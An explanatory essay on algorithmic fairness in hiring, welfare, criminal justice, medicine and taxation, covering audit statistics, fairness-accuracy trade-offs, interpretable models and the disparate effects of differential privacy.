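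A milder version of this has happened on a large scale. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the vendor pymetrics' records of 4.2 million job applications. These came from 3.4 million people between 2018 and 2022, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model then labels each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend", and employers are unlikely to consider anyone labelled "do not recommend".

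With all positions combined, the tool recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Every racial group's ratio was above 0.8, as the vendor had found in its published analysis. The researchers then calculated the ratios for each position, as intended under the federal guidelines, and counted those that were below 0.8 and statistically significant.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
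|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 47 of 883 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Further recommendations at the most selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

With so many comparisons, some positions would fail by chance, so these counts include a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. Without it, 136 positions would have failed for Black applicants. News accounts have confused the second and third rows. Even the authors' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), reports that 26% of Black applicants applied to such positions, but the paper's figure is 26% of applications from Black applicants.

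Grouping positions by occupation hid most of the adverse impact. A group ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering. Looking at race alone also hid adverse impact. When the researchers split applicants by both race and sex, 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women.

The vendor aims to remove bias from every model before release, and outside researchers whose work it funded found that it had done so in the seven models they inspected, so it was not obviously careless. HR Dive reports that Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the new study, had expected the algorithms to be "an example of best practice". Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) reports that the team does not know what causes the disparities. Lichtenberg's *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026) reports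 that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whom the employers hired, or whether a less discriminatory method would have served them equally well. The results may not apply to tools that read CVs. But the researchers probably undercounted the affected positions, because about 60% of applicants did not report their race and they left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants did.

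### When a group is too small to test

Splitting results by job means that each comparison involves fewer people. The two invented jobs have the same impact ratio, but only one of them would fail the full test, which also requires statistical significance. The usual statistic divides the gap in pass rates by the gap that chance would typically produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' pass rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the combined pass rate. A z above 1.96 counts as significant. In job 1, z is 0.15/0.056, or 2.7. In job 2, z is 0.06/0.045, or 1.3, so an auditor would report no significant difference.

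That is weak evidence that job 2 is fair. If the tool really does pass 20% of white and 14% of Black applicants, a test on 300 and 100 people would detect the gap only about one time in four. The chance of detecting a real gap is the test's *statistical power*, and researchers usually aim for 80%. With equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

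where 7.85 comes from combining 80% power with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. For job 2, this is 7.85 × (0.160 + 0.120) / 0.0036, or about 610 people in each group. If there are still three white applicants for every Black one, the auditor needs about 420 Black and 1,260 white applicants. Because the gap is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the numbers.

An auditor can avoid both misleading pooled figures and separate figures that are too small to test by comparing people within each job and then adding up the results. If race made no difference, about 116 Black applicants would have passed in job 1 and 18 or 19 in job 2, or about 135 in total, but only 119 did. The shortfall of 16 is 2.9 times what chance would typically produce, which is stronger evidence than either job gives alone. This method, the *Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test*, works best when most jobs show a gap in the same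 direction. If a tool favours Black applicants in one job and white applicants in another, the differences can still cancel out.

Published audits sometimes rely on far smaller groups. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) passed another hiring product from Harver on data from 285 applicants. The audit compared each racial group with the one selected most often, which was a group of 12 Asian applicants who all passed. Among Black applicants, 84.6% passed, which gave a ratio of 0.85. If one of the 12 Asian applicants had failed, that ratio would have been 0.92. Among men of two or more races, six of eight passed, which gave a ratio of 0.75. This is below the four-fifths mark, but the audit's criteria require only that the company explain such a result. One more pass would have raised the ratio to 0.88.

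The same audit shows that when nearly everyone passes, a ratio of pass rates can hide a large relative difference in rejection rates. The tool recommended 92.6% of men and 85.0% of women, a ratio of 0.92, well above the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires. But it rejected 7.4% of men and 15.0% of women, twice the rate, though the gap is not statistically significant in a sample of this size. The tool could have rejected women three and a half times as often as men without breaking the rule. Employers can also change the threshold, and the tests covered only one setting, so the ratios could be quite different at an employer that sets a stricter one.

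Medical audits have the same limits. Tuttle and colleagues describe the sepsis model's performance as similar across racial groups. Its recall was 63% for white patients and 60% for Black patients. But only 77 of the Black patients' stays involved sepsis, so the figures are compatible with recall for Black patients being anywhere from 8 points higher to 15 points lower than for white patients. An audit that published this range would show a hospital how uncertain the comparison is.

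### When the same person fails everywhere

An employer that audits every position separately still sees only its own applicants, so it can't tell whether the people it turned down were also turned down elsewhere by a similar model. Bommasani and colleagues could check this because they were able to follow individuals from one employer to another.

Of the people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, 10% were recommended for none. On average, the tool did not recommend 41.8% of applications, so if each decision were independent, roughly 3% of people would get no recommendation in four applications (0.418⁴). The researchers used a more careful baseline, based on each position's own rate, and found more people with no recommendations than expected at every number of applications. Only 522 people applied to ten positions, and 4% of them, about 20 people, were recommended for none.

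Pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days, so if the applicant applies again within that time, it calculates a new score from the same data. Most of the games are also the same for all positions. In rare cases, employers shared a model, which guaranteed the same score. The study found 42 models in use at more than one company.

For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, which did not all rely on one vendor. The share of applicants who got no callback from any company was about what we would expect if each company had decided independently. The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, because the experiment covered only entry-level jobs and the researchers had to treat similar invented CVs as belonging to the same person.

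Repeated rejection can be correct, because someone who lacks a skill that several employers want will fail with all of them, however good the tests are. The study didn't measure how well the rejected applicants would have done in the jobs, so it can't separate this from a shared flaw in the models. It did find that applying elsewhere could have helped. When pymetrics ran 939 sampled applicants through 495 of its models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But people don't apply to hundreds of jobs at once. In a simulation where people applied more widely within realistic limits, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

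### When equally good models disagree

When a shared model rejects someone, the rejection is a greater concern if the vendor could just as easily have chosen a model that would have accepted them. Such a model often exists, because equally accurate models can disagree about individuals. Researchers call this *predictive multiplicity*.

The benefit agency from the first section shows how large the disagreement could be. Its model flags 560 applications rightly and 1,860 wrongly. A second model could have the same counts, and so the same accuracy, recall and precision, but wrongly flag a different 1,860 people and miss a different 140 errors. The two models would then disagree about 4,000 of the 10,000 applications, although every metric in the agency's table would be the same. For 3,720 people who had made no error, a delay in payment would depend on which model the agency installed.

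Such disagreement can have trivial causes. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that two models trained on samples from the same population may often give very different predictions for the same case. In medicine, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that some patients' results depended on the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices during training. An equally good model could give a patient a different result, and the accuracy figure would not show this.

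The 4,000 disagreements are a worst case, however. Models that learn from similar data tend to find many of the same patterns and make many of the same mistakes. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), which examines predictions of reoffending, concludes that disagreement may be far less severe than worst-case analysis suggests, even when many equally good models exist. The severity depends on how far the models' predictions overlap, which a developer can measure by training several models and counting how often they agree about each person.

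Whether the disagreement affects decisions also depends on how much weight caseworkers give the score. If they give it little, switching models may change few outcomes. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that there is very little evidence on this from systems in use.

When models give different results for the same person, an agency can hold back the automatic flag and have a staff member examine the case. This takes staff time, but the time goes to cases where the data are least conclusive. Because many models can be equally accurate, developers can also look for one with smaller gaps between groups.

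## Does making a system fairer make it less accurate?

If two models are equally accurate, an agency can switch to the one with smaller gaps between groups. Once no such alternative remains, narrowing the gaps further reduces accuracy. The rules still worth considering form the *Pareto frontier*, the set of decision rules for which no alternative is better on one objective without being worse on another. A system that falls short of the frontier may therefore be able to meet a fairness requirement without losing accuracy. For a system already on the frontier, the loss of accuracy depends mainly on how risk is distributed within each group.

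### A hundred places to give out

Suppose an agency has 100 places of support for 300 people, and a well-calibrated model estimates each person's chance of needing one.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at 60% risk | 80 | 20 |
| People at 50% risk | – | 80 |
| People at 30% risk | 120 | – |
| Expected number in need | 84 | 52 |

To reach as many people in need as possible, the agency gives the places to the 100 people at 60% risk. On average, 60 of them need support, 48 in group A and 12 in group B. Recall is 57% in group A (48 of 84) and 23% in group B (12 of 52), even though group B has the higher average risk, 52% against 42%. Group A gets most of the places because it has more people at 60% risk.

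The agency can narrow the gap by moving places from people in group A at 60% risk to people in group B at 50%. Each move lowers the expected number of people reached by 0.1.

| Places for group B | People in need reached | Recall, group A | Recall, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 57% | 23% |
| 30 | 59 | 50% | 33% |
| 40 | 58 | 43% | 42% |
| 50 | 57 | 36% | 52% |

The first three rows are on the frontier. The last is not, because giving group B 40 places reaches more people and leaves a smaller gap. Drawing 100 names at random is not on the frontier either, because it would reach only about 45 people in need. It would give both groups the same recall on average, but the agency can reach 58 with equal recall. Because the number of places is fixed, the other metrics fall when the number reached falls. From the first row to the third, precision drops from 60% to 58% and accuracy from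 61% to 60%.

A fairness condition can never raise the best achievable result, because every rule that meets the condition was already available without it. *The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection* (2026) defines the *price of fairness*, in simplified notation, as V₀ − V₁, where V₀ is the best value among all rules and V₁ is the best among the fair ones. In the example, it is 60 − 58, or two people. Besides this loss, the paper counts the data an agency needs to reliably identify the best fair rule.

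The same condition can reduce accuracy much more, even with the same number of places. Suppose group B instead has 100 people, each with a 20% risk of needing support. The agency reaches the most people in need by giving every place to group A, 80 to people at 60% risk and 20 to people at 30%. This reaches 54 people in need. Equal recall requires giving about 42 places to group B, which lowers the number reached to about 43 and accuracy from 68% to 61%.

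The accuracy lost by moving one place depends on the difference between the risk of the person who loses it and the risk of the person who gains it. In the first case, those risks were 60% and 50%, while in the second, most places move from someone at 60% to someone at 20%. An agency therefore needs to know how risk is distributed in each group to estimate the loss, which it can't do from a general rule about fairness and accuracy.

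### Which rules are on the frontier?

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, worked out the best rules for judges who decide whether to detain defendants before trial. If a defendant has a probability p of committing a violent crime when released, detention prevents p crimes on average. It also has a cost c, the harm of detention measured in crimes. With d equal to 1 for people the rule detains and 0 for everyone else, the value of a rule is

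E[d × (p − c)]

Each detained person adds p − c, so the best rule detains everyone whose p is above c, regardless of group, and releases everyone else.

If judges must detain the same share of each group, they do best by detaining the riskiest people in each, so the cut-off falls at different risks in different groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that the best rule with equal false positive rates has this form too. A rule that detains some lower-risk people in a group while releasing higher-risk people in the same group can't be the best. Swapping them frees more people who would not have offended than it newly detains, so the group's false positive rate falls. The judge can then detain more people until the rate is back where it was, which prevents more crime at the same false positive rate.

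The two groups' thresholds are the same only if their risk distributions happen to align, which is unlikely. Equal average risk is not enough, because one group may have more people at very high and very low risk. In the 100-places example, equalizing recall requires a threshold of 60% in group A and 50% in group B, with a random draw among people tied at the threshold.

*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) extends the result from full equality to every point on the frontier, and to fairness measures based on how much a decision helps or harms the person. Every rule on the frontier still applies a threshold to each group. Locating the frontier requires only the distribution of risk in each group, so an auditor can estimate how much performance is lost as fairness increases without building a fair model.

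They also found that the system can end up acting on people below the threshold instead of those above it. In their example, a treatment gives a sick patient one unit of benefit and does a healthy patient one unit of harm. A patient with probability p of being ill has an expected benefit of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is negative when p is below 50%. The decision maker gains 1 from treating a sick patient but loses only 0.5 from treating a healthy one, and so prefers to treat everyone whose probability of being ill is above 33%. They measure fairness by the gap in average benefit between two simulated groups.

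The rules on the frontier close the gap by lowering the better-off group's benefit. They first treat more of its low-risk patients, whom the treatment tends to harm. Once everyone in the group is treated, they withdraw treatment from the patients most likely to be ill, because this is now the way to close the gap with the least loss to the decision maker. Leaving out a patient who is certainly ill lowers the group's benefit by 1, and the decision maker loses 1. Leaving out a patient with a 60% chance of being ill lowers the benefit by 0.2, and the decision maker loses 0.4, which is twice as much per unit of benefit removed.

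Few people would call that fair, so being on the frontier doesn't prove that a rule is ethical. It means only that nobody can improve one number without worsening the other. *Algorithm Design* (2021) describes a similar problem with error rates. If the available data favour one group strongly enough, some rules on the frontier narrow the gap between the groups' error rates by increasing errors for both.

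Equalising screening rates between groups can harm patients in both. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) estimated diabetes risk for 18,000 people in a US health survey. Screening is worthwhile for patients whose risk is above about 1.5%, and that rule would screen 93% of Asian patients and 76% of White patients. Screening the riskiest 85% of each group would equalise the rates, but it would lower the threshold to about 1% for White patients and raise it to about 2.5% for Asian patients. Some White patients would then have tests that do them more harm than good, and some Asian patients would miss tests they need. Equalising recall has much the same effect. Recall is already above 98% in both groups with a single threshold, and equalising it at 99.3% requires thresholds of 0.9% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients. Screening places are not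 scarce here, so refusing a test to an Asian patient doesn't free one for anybody else.

### How large is the cost in practice?

Some studies have found that making a system fairer causes almost no loss of accuracy. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) examined four programmes with limited capacity: mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail in Kansas, housing inspections in San Jose, support for pupils at risk of dropping out in El Salvador, and a hypothetical service for US teachers whose classroom fundraising might fail. Without adjustment, the models' recall differed widely between groups. In Kansas it was 50% higher for white people than for others, and in El Salvador the disparity reached 250%.

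The researchers set a separate threshold for each group to equalise recall in one period, then tested those thresholds on the next. The gaps in recall shrank substantially, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any programme. A one-point drop can still matter, since it would amount to 100 pupils across El Salvador's 10,000 places, but it is a small loss of precision for closing gaps of that size.

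Their suggested explanation fits the first version of the 100-places example. When places are scarce, the threshold is high, and many people just below it are also in need, so moving a place from one group to another reduces accuracy only slightly. Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses of accuracy in programmes with more places, or where the data predict much less well for one group. Four programmes are too few to show how common those conditions are.

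A developer can also keep the same thresholds and retrain the model repeatedly, looking for an equally accurate version with a smaller gap. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, trained thousands of models of three types on public data about income, employment and mortgages. For many combinations of dataset and model type, the gap in selection rates between white people and everyone else varied by about 20% from the best model to the worst. Accuracy varied by less than 5% in almost all of these combinations, so a developer could usually choose the model with the smallest gap and lose very little accuracy.

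The main exception was on the mortgage data, where the random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) with the smallest gap was about 5% less accurate. The search took little computation, because after about 60 models each additional one was expected to improve the result by only hundredths of a percent. However, each dataset sample had only 3,000 people. Lenders often have hundreds of thousands of records or more, and Hays and colleagues expect models trained on that much data to vary less, which would leave less to gain from searching.

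Other studies have found trade-offs that are hard to dismiss. Corbett-Davies and colleagues applied their theory to 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, using a model that predicts rearrest for a violent crime within two years. They compared rules that each detain 30% of defendants. In the table, "low risk" means that the person would have been released under a single risk threshold.

| Fairness condition | Share of detainees who are low risk | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
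|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single threshold would detain Black defendants at more than twice the rate of white defendants (40% versus 18%). Among people with no later arrest for a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The percentage rise in crime is relative to the level under a single threshold, so it is not directly comparable with the one-point change in precision that Rodolfa and colleagues measured.

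Fairness can also reduce the total benefit when one group is more expensive to help. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city that spends $10,000 on rides to court for people who might otherwise miss a hearing. As in Boston, Black residents lived farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. Spending the money wherever it prevented the most missed hearings produced 730 extra appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Giving Black residents half the rides produced 710 extra appearances, just under 3% fewer.

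The choice of fairness measure can matter more than the decision to use one. In a simulation of online advertising, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that one fairness condition lowered the platform's value by about 0.01%, while another lowered it by some 400 times as much. Losses were also much larger when base rates were higher and differed more between groups. In environmental policy, *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026) examines how to share benefits between richer and poorer areas. A fair policy needed a budget of at least 30% to leave richer areas no worse off than under the most efficient policy with a 20% budget. Even then, it left a larger gap between richer and poorer areas than a fair policy without that guarantee.

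### When the system starts below the frontier

The "price of fairness" is the difference in performance between the best rule and the best fair rule. Agencies seldom start from the best rule, and if their current rule falls short of the best achievable trade-off between accuracy and fairness, they may be able to improve both at once.

When unfairness comes from errors, reducing the errors can make a system both fairer and more accurate. US property taxes are a large-scale example. Local assessors estimate what each home is worth, and the owner pays tax in proportion. Suppose an assessor with little data values two homes at $200,000 each, when one would sell for $100,000 and the other for $300,000. At a tax rate of 1%, both owners pay $2,000, which is 2% of the cheaper home's value and 0.67% of the more expensive one's. If the assessor then uses neighbourhood data to revise the estimates to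 $150,000 and $250,000, the errors halve and the owners pay 1.5% and 0.83% of their homes' values.

Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, tested this tradeoff on 26 million property sales in 2,844 counties, about 95% of the total. They measured fairness by whether owners of cheaper homes faced higher assessments relative to sale prices. On one such measure, these owners did in 98% of counties. One test compared a simple model that used three features of each property with a model that used all the features on record. Another added census data about the neighbourhood to the county's existing assessments.

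| | More property features | Added census data |
|---|---|---|
| Counties tested | 2,059 | 1,619 |
| Significant change in both accuracy and fairness | 908 | 238 |
| Both improved | 907 | 229 |
| One improved and the other got worse | 1 | 9 |

Greater accuracy doesn't always bring greater fairness. Appeals by homeowners can make assessments more accurate but the tax less fair, because they correct real errors but owners of expensive homes appeal more often. In Cook County, Illinois, the most expensive fifth of homes had four times as many appeals per home as the least expensive fifth. Smith and colleagues also caution that trade-offs may be more common where assessors are already close to the frontier. Census data brought no significant improvement in most of the counties tested.

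Better data can also move the frontier. In the first 100-places example, suppose new information shows that the 80 people in group B at 50% risk consist of 40 people at 80% and 40 at 20%. The agency can now give 68 places to group A and 32 to group B, which reaches about 66 people in need, with recall of 49% in both groups. With the old data, even the most efficient rule reached only 60. The theorem still holds, because the best rule without a fairness condition now reaches 68.

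An auditor can test whether a system is below the frontier. In *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024) split the available records in two, search one part for a rule that is fairer and no less accurate, and use the other to check that the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. They repeat this with different splits so that an analyst can't report only the most favourable one. They applied the test to the hospital algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for health need, and found that a large gain in fairness was possible without losing accuracy. Such evidence matters in US discrimination cases, where an organisation may have to show that a less discriminatory rule would not serve its purpose.

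Wilms and Heitz tested a published method for making models fair on US census data about income and found that it was less accurate than necessary at every level of fairness they compared. Even when the method was set to maximize accuracy alone, it accepted some people just below the threshold and refused some just above it. Developers who relied on it would be misled about how much accuracy they must give up for fairness.

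### When the records or the goal are wrong

The measured loss of accuracy also depends on whether the recorded outcomes are right. In the first 100-places example, suppose the 80 people in group B with a recorded risk of 50% really have a risk of 65%, because the agency hears about fewer of their problems. Moving 20 places to them appears to lower the number of people reached from 60 to 58, but it actually raises it to 61. The fairness condition partly makes up for the error in the records, though an agency that knew the real risks could reach 64.

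The COMPAS data from Broward County record arrests rather than crimes. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue that if police arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour, a model that predicts arrests accurately overstates their risk of offending. A fairness condition that makes the model worse at predicting arrests may then bring its predictions closer to actual behaviour. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai conclude that fairness need not reduce the kind of accuracy that matters.

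This is a good reason to doubt the 9% figure, but it doesn't show that the true figure is zero. As they note, there are no reliable data on who commits crimes, only on whom police arrest. Neither side can measure how a fairness condition affects actual crime. Biased records can also make the figure too low. If the true risk of the 80 people in group B were 35%, moving the 20 places would reach five fewer people, not two as the records suggest.

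Even with correct records, the metric may not measure what the agency wants to achieve. The support agency counts the people in need whom it reaches, but its purpose is presumably to prevent harm. Suppose support prevents harm for a third of the people in need it reaches in group A and half of those in group B, perhaps because group B has less help from elsewhere. Selecting the people at highest risk then prevents harm to 22 people (16 in group A and 6 in group B). The rule with nearly equal recall reaches fewer people in need but prevents harm to 23 (12 in group A and 11 in group B).

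Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. They call their measure "immediate" utility because it leaves out the long-term effects of decisions, such as the effect of detention on a community. It also assumes that every violent crime does equal harm and that detention harms everyone equally. They say their formal results would still hold if these harms varied from person to person, but the estimates for Broward County could change.

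### Should equal scores mean equal treatment?

Many people object to group-specific thresholds even when little accuracy is lost, because two people with the same score can get different decisions. In the 100-places example, making recall nearly equal means moving 20 places from people in group A at 60% risk to people in group B at 50%. Someone in group A who loses a place this way could fairly say that they needed it more and lost it because of their group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that a single threshold satisfies one important idea of equality, that everyone faces the same standard. The objection is especially strong in detention, where group-specific thresholds would lock up one person while releasing another who is more dangerous.

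One reply is that the same score can rest on more information for one group than for another. Corbett-Davies and colleagues themselves give an example. Suppose 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants would reoffend, and a court detains anyone whose risk score is above 30%. An official who wants to free every white defendant can ignore their individual records and give them all a score of 20%, while using Black defendants' records to sort them into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, but the court detains only Black defendants. An agency can produce the same pattern unintentionally if it has better data on one group.

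Removing race from the model doesn't guarantee an equal standard either. In the diabetes study, a model without race and ethnicity estimated a risk of 1.15% for some Asian patients whose actual rate was close to 2%. It would have left nearly 14% of Asian patients without a test they could expect to benefit from. Wilms and Heitz also found that the fairness method in their income test applied different thresholds to different groups. The method never had access to the protected attribute, but other details in the data were enough for it to treat the groups differently.

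A second reply concerns the purpose of the fairness condition. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues distinguish between people who value such a condition for its own sake and people who see it as a means to better outcomes. For people who want better outcomes, equal screening rates for diabetes are hard to defend because they harm patients in both groups. But when help is scarce, a place that one person loses goes to someone else, so it is reasonable to care how the places are shared as well as how many people they reach. When the researchers asked 144 Americans how to allocate rides to court, only 19% preferred the option with the most appearances. The most common choice was to give each group rides in proportion to its share of the population, but answers varied widely, and a poll of this size can't settle what a city should do.

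## What do explanation, privacy and protection against manipulation cost?

Like fairness requirements, ethical guidelines' demands for explanation, privacy and protection against manipulation can make a system less accurate. They limit which models a developer can use or what a model can learn, and any loss of accuracy may mostly affect particular people.

### Explanation

A model is *interpretable* if a person can follow how it gets from the inputs to the score. One of the simplest kinds is a scoring rule, which adds up a few points. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives one that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. The rule adds a point for being 18 to 24 at release, subtracts one for being 40 or over, and adds points for prior arrests. With no prior arrests, a 20-year-old scores 1 (a 50% risk),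 a 30-year-old scores 0 (27%) and a 45-year-old scores −1 (12%). An algorithm chose the features and the points, but anyone can check the sum by hand.

Other models are *opaque*, meaning that they are too complex to follow or that their owner keeps them secret. Boosted trees, for example, add up the outputs of many small decision trees. On a fixed dataset, restricting developers to simple models can't raise the best achievable accuracy, for the same reason that a fairness condition can't. Some methods make the exchange explicit. One that Rudin describes looks for the model with the lowest value of

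share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, the model gains a rule only if that rule removes at least one percentage point of error.

Rudin argues that interpretable models often lose negligible accuracy when the data are in tables with meaningful columns, such as age or income. In Broward County, three rules predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS. They predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. COMPAS uses over 130 inputs, and if each of 130 had an independent 1% chance of a typing error, 73% of defendants would have at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Interpretable models can also help developers find faults in the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset,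 but understanding the results and correcting the data improved performance significantly.

Newer interpretable models are less restrictive than scoring rules. An *explainable boosting machine* learns a curve for each input and for some pairs of inputs, then adds up the values. A caseworker can see, for instance, how much an applicant's rent raised the score. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven models of this additive type with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between predictive performance and interpretability.

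Three comparisons have more mixed results. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) averages results over 40 datasets. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) tests ten models on a health survey of 442,067 Americans to identify people who had had a heart attack. *TabAbax* (2026), a report by the makers of a competing model, reproduces the October 2026 results of TabArena, a public benchmark with 51 datasets.

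| | Explainable boosting machine | XGBoost (boosted trees) | Best opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean AUC, 40 datasets | 0.919 | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| AUC, heart attack survey | 0.843 | 0.843 | 0.844 |
| Average gap to the best method on each dataset, TabArena | 20.6% | 17.8% | 3.3% |

The explainable boosting machine matches boosted trees in the first two rows and comes close in the third. The leaders on TabArena are *tabular foundation models*, which developers train in advance on a very large number of tables, so they need only an agency's past cases as examples. They have improved quickly. Boosted trees were among the leaders in *TabArena* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, but by October 2026 the best of them ranked 25th of 99 methods. The gap is relative to the model's error, so it can look larger than it is. If a model has an AUC of 0.90 and we count the missing 0.10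 as its error, reducing that error by 20% raises the AUC to 0.92.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues included two older foundation models, and neither was meaningfully better. One took 19 minutes to score 88,413 people, while the explainable boosting machine took a tenth of a second. The choice of inputs mattered much more than the choice of model. Removing two inputs that mostly reflect an existing diagnosis lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, roughly ten times the difference between the best and worst of the ten models.

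Very simple models can fail badly. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs) scored 0.70 on one dataset and XGBoost 0.72, using a measure that combines precision and recall. On another dataset, they scored 0.36 and 0.97. A single decision tree, which is also interpretable, scored 0.93 there, so interpretability in general did not cause logistic regression's low score. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) found no stable ranking of interpretable models across 79 classification datasets, so a developer has to try several.

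A small average loss in accuracy can matter a lot to the people it affects. Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from dead donors in the United States go unused, many because they deteriorate while the search for a recipient works down the waiting list. Skipping part of the list can save a kidney but is unfair to the patients passed over. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) compared readable rules with XGBoost for identifying the kidneys that need part of the list skipped. The rules settled 93.5% of cases and left the rest to XGBoost. This combination was 80.2% accurate, compared with 81.5% for XGBoost alone. But of 2,738 better-quality kidneys that had gone unused, the rules flagged 1,920 and XGBoost flagged 2,079. The patients who might have received the other 159 kidneys bear the loss, although a flag doesn't guarantee a transplant.

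Readable rules also let people check whether past practice should be copied. Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent compare 113 of the rules with medical research, and it proposed reversing eight. Six of these concern kidneys with acute injury, which recent studies suggest can do as well as other kidneys after transplant. Clinicians still need to review the proposals, but if the proposals are right, some of XGBoost's advantage may come from predicting refusals that were mistakes.

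An agency can instead keep an opaque model and add a second, simpler one to explain its decisions. This doesn't make the decisions less accurate, but Rudin points out that if the explanation model agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time. A person who receives an explanation can't tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.

### Privacy

A model can reveal information about the people in its training data. In a *membership inference* attack, someone works out whether a particular person's record was in that data. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that identifies depression, where learning that a patient's record was in the training data could reveal their diagnosis.

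*Differential privacy* reduces this risk by adding random noise, so that the result would be almost as likely without any one person's data. Formally, for a procedure M, any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of results S,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. If δ, a small allowance for exceptions, is zero, adding one person's record can make a result at most 1.1 times as likely when ε is 0.1, 2.7 times when it is 1, and about 22,000 times when it is 10. Each calculation on the same data adds to the total ε, and the agency has to set a limit on that total in advance.

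Suppose an agency wants to know how often applications contain errors in two groups of known size. A standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε to each group's count of applications with errors.

| | 5,000 applications, 500 with errors | 50 applications, 5 with errors |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 10% |
| Average distortion when ε = 1 | 0.02 points | 2 points |
| Average distortion when ε = 0.1 | 0.2 points | 20 points |

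The noise is the same size in both groups because it has to hide one person in either case. In the small group, it can be larger than the figure the agency wants to measure.

Private training can also make it harder for a neural network to learn from small groups. At each step, the computer works out how to change the model to fit each record better, reduces any change above a fixed limit to that limit (*clipping*), and adds noise to the total. Records from a small group tend to require larger changes because the model mostly fits everyone else, so clipping removes more of what it could learn from them. Each batch also contains few such records to outweigh the noise.

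Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, measured the effect on a model that recognises handwritten digits. They cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500. Without privacy protection, the model recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. With differential privacy at an ε of about 6, it recognised 77% of 8s and 98% of 2s. Clipping alone left accuracy on the 8s at 93%, so most of the damage came from combining it with noise. They found similar patterns in photographs of faces and in tweets. In wildlife photographs, however, the model still did well on reptiles, a fairly rare class, so group size is not the only factor.

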